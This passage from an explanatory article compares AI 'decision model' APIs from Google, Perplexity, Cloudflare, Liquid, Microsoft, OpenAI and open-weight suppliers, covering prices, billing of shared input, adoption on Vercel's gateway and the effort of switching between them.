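Google already uses the technology in Gemini Notebook, its research and note-taking product, to sort queries by complexity. This cut the delay on everyday queries by up to 40%, according to AlternativeTo's *Google launches new Gemini Decisions API for better decision-making in AI applications* (2026). Outside developers can use the model through Google AI Studio, which has a limited free tier. Support in Google Cloud, where many large companies buy their computing, is due later.

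### Perplexity, Cloudflare, Liquid and Anthropic

Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, offers Decider in a standard and a Flash version. In Artificial Analysis's November tests, the standard version cost $68 per million tasks, and no cheaper decision model scored higher on the firm's index. Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers websites, offers Clef and Clef Flash. Clef was the most expensive decision model tested, at $859 per million tasks.

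Liquid AI's d1 came out after Jev and accepts requests in Jev's format. Like Decider and OpenAI's model, the larger d1-ultra could meet Saha and Husain's minimums for automatic alerts.

Anthropic doesn't seem to offer a decision model. Its only entry in Artificial Analysis's comparison is Claude Haiku 5.5, an ordinary language model that, at its maximum reasoning setting, cost $6,240 per million tasks and took about 33 seconds per task. A developer who wants to stay with Anthropic can ask Claude for a one-word answer, but that involves the delay and output charges that decision models avoid.

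### Models that run on a company's own machines

Amazon's Strands Decider has two billion parameters and downloadable weights. Liquid also offers downloadable weights for a three-billion-parameter version of d1, as does H2O.ai for H2O-Lightning, which has four billion. Larger open-weight models include Surogate's Rune, with 26 billion parameters, and deck-31B, with 31 billion.

A parameter usually takes two bytes of memory, so Strands Decider needs about 4 GB and deck-31B about 62 GB, plus working space. A good laptop could run Strands Decider, but deck-31B needs a high-end graphics card or a compressed copy.

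Of 129 open decision models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, 84 use Qwen as their base, according to 董 in *微软新模型底座是阿里Qwen，超六成决策模型都基于Qwen开发*. The article also names Perplexity and Cloudflare among the companies building on Qwen. Developers therefore have less variety to choose from than the number of models suggests. Two models with the same base may make some of the same mistakes, so a company that uses a second decision model to check the first should choose one with a different base.

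A company that runs a model in-house keeps customers' messages on its own computers. It also decides when the model changes, so a supplier's update won't break a threshold the company tested in November.

Hosting a model yourself rarely saves money at moderate volumes. If a suitable graphics card rents for $2 an hour, it costs about $1,460 a month. The same money would buy 14.6 billion input tokens from OpenAI, enough for 36 million tickets of 400 tokens each. The comparison would be different for a company that already owns an idle machine, though its staff would still have to keep the service running.

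### The main choices compared

A date with "by" means the model was already in use or being tested by then, and a dash marks a detail to check with the supplier. Prices with "about" are calculated from the cost of Artificial Analysis's tests, not taken from a price list.

| Maker and model | Released (2026) | Input | Price per million input tokens | Shared input billed | Own machines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
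| OpenAI, Decisions API | 22 October | Text, images | $0.10; $0.01 cached | Probably once | No |
| TypeSafe, Jev | September | Text | $0.042 | – | No |
| Microsoft-Decision-1.1 | 18 November | Text, images | $0.042 to $0.050 | – | No for version 1; – for 1.1 |
| Google, Gemini Decision 1 | 11 November | Text, images, audio, video | $0.10 | Once | No |
| Perplexity, Decider | By 20 October | – | About $0.02 | Once | – |
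| Perplexity, Decider Flash | By 8 November | – | About $0.01 | Per question | – |
| Cloudflare, Clef | By 8 November | – | About $0.25 if billed once, $0.04 if per question | – | – |
| Liquid, d1 | By 12 October | – | – | – | Yes, the 3B version |
| Nace AI, Drex Max | By 8 November | – | About $0.03 | Once | – |
| Fastino Labs, GLiDE | By 8 November | – | $0.04 | Per question | – |
| Amazon, Strands Decider | By 12 October | – | Own running costs | Not applicable | Yes |
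| H2O.ai, H2O-Lightning | By 12 October | – | Own running costs | Not applicable | Yes |

### Why one model cost nearly eight times as much as another

GLiDE's list price is only a third higher than Drex Max's, but it cost 7.6 times as much in Artificial Analysis's tests, at $780 per million tasks compared with $102. This is because GLiDE processes each question in a separate pass and charges for the document every time. At list prices, those costs correspond to about 19,500 billed tokens per task for GLiDE and about 3,400 for Drex Max.

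Perplexity's Decider Flash costs half as much per token as standard Decider, but it can be more expensive overall because Perplexity charges for the document with every question. The bill came to $196 for Decider Flash and $68 for standard Decider.

With only one question per document, Flash would have been the cheaper of the two. Suppose a document has C tokens and a developer asks *n* questions of *q* tokens each. Billing once covers C + nq tokens, and billing per question covers n(C + q). At half the token price, per-question billing is cheaper when:

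n(C + q) < 2(C + nq)

For the help desk's 300-token ticket and 100-token questions, Flash and the standard version cost the same with three questions. Flash is cheaper with one or two, and the standard version is cheaper with four or more. If the help desk adds its 2,000-token refund policy to each request, Flash costs 38% more than the standard version with three questions and about 4.7 times as much with fifteen.

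Google charges for shared input once per request, and each additional question adds only the tokens in its own instructions and criteria. OpenAI probably does the same.

One likely advantage of separate passes is that adding a question to the list can't change the model's answers to the others if each pass contains only one question.

### How much do developers use decision models?

Some of the best adoption figures come from Vercel, which hosts web applications. Its AI Gateway passes requests from customers' software to models from many suppliers. The share of teams that used Jev in its first 24 hours there was more than twice that of any other recent model, according to Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history*. The figure includes every team that tried Jev, and some may have sent a few test questions and never come back.

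By October, decision models reportedly handled one in four requests on the gateway. That would be remarkable for a kind of product that barely existed in August, but it is much less than a quarter of AI use by any ordinary measure.

Decision requests are short and cheap. Suppose a company sends 25 decision requests to Jev and 75 requests for written answers to GPT-6 Sol, each with 400 input tokens, and Sol generates 300 tokens per answer. The written answers would cost 28.5 cents in total, and the decisions would cost about 0.04 cents, or about 0.15% of the company's spending on the two models.

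Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports a similar split for open-weight models, another cheap group. In June, these models processed 29% of the gateway's tokens but received under 4% of the spending, so their average token cost at most about a tenth as much as the average token from other models. The index predates Jev, so it can't be used to check the October figure.

The request count also depends on how a developer writes the program. A help desk that asks its three questions separately makes three requests per ticket, while one that combines them gets the same answers with one request. The count also doesn't show how much depends on each answer. One request might decide whether to lock a customer's account, and the next might only pick a label for a chart.

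Vercel's customers also differ from most companies because they build web software and tend to try new tools early. The gateway's figures exclude companies that call OpenAI or Microsoft directly, or run Strands Decider on their own machines.

### How much work is it to switch?

Moving from Jev to Microsoft takes the least work. Both use the same three question types and the same fields, including `noul`, Jev's name for a yes/no question. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) explains that the name is short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution for events with two outcomes. A developer mainly has to change the web address, the login details and the model name. But Jev's replies include a `confidence` field that Microsoft's documentation doesn't mention, so a program that reads that field could fail.

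Moving from OpenAI takes somewhat more rewriting. In the shared format, the context goes in `state` instead of `input`, and each option can have its own description, such as "Charges, invoices, and refunds" for billing. The help desk could move its explanations of the options from its general instructions into these descriptions.

According to Microsoft's documentation, a choice returns a probability for every option, so the program can check whether "account access" was a close second to "billing". A score returns a probability for each level and the probability-weighted average of the levels, which are numbered from zero. On a three-level severity scale, "medium" is therefore 1 and "high" is 2, so a program written as if "medium" were 2 would treat every high-severity ticket as medium.

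Developers switching models need to take more care with the probabilities than with the code. In *What Gemini Decision 1 means for AI classification*, Owen (2026) relays Willison's observation that Jev and OpenAI's API return 1.0 or 0.0 for yes/no questions, whereas Gemini returned values such as 0.92 and 0.05 for a video. This can't be true of every question, since Jev gave heads 0.80 in the coin-toss test. But a program that acts only when the value is exactly 1.0 might work with one supplier and do nothing with Gemini. Owen advises checking every threshold and equality test before switching.

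### When to choose OpenAI, and when to look elsewhere

OpenAI has the strongest case with companies that need decisions during live phone calls, because it has already connected the API to GPT-Live. Google's audio input suits recordings better. It lets the model judge the sound itself, including a caller's tone, which a transcript leaves out.

Image input was a good reason to choose OpenAI over Jev in October, but Microsoft and Google now accept images too. OpenAI still has an advantage with very long documents because its context window of 1.05 million tokens is about four times Google's. Only OpenAI could accept the thousand-page contract of 600,000 tokens in one request.

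Microsoft customers can choose a data zone in the US, the EU or Asia-Pacific, while OpenAI's October announcement lists only the US and the EU. Microsoft charges $0.050 per million tokens in the EU zone, which is 19% more than its global price but half of OpenAI's standard rate. A hospital or bank that can't let customer messages leave its own systems needs a model it can download and run itself.

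A company that starts from scratch, sends short texts and cares mainly about price should try Decider, Microsoft and Jev before OpenAI. Sorting a million 400-token tickets would cost about $8 with Decider, $16.80 with Microsoft or Jev, and $40 with OpenAI. OpenAI's caching discount can still make it cheaper than Microsoft or Jev when every request repeats a long policy.

For a help desk with 10,000 tickets a month, all these differences come to less than a dollar. If the help desk already uses OpenAI for its written replies, a second supplier would have to be noticeably more accurate on the help desk's tickets to justify another contract and another set of thresholds to maintain.
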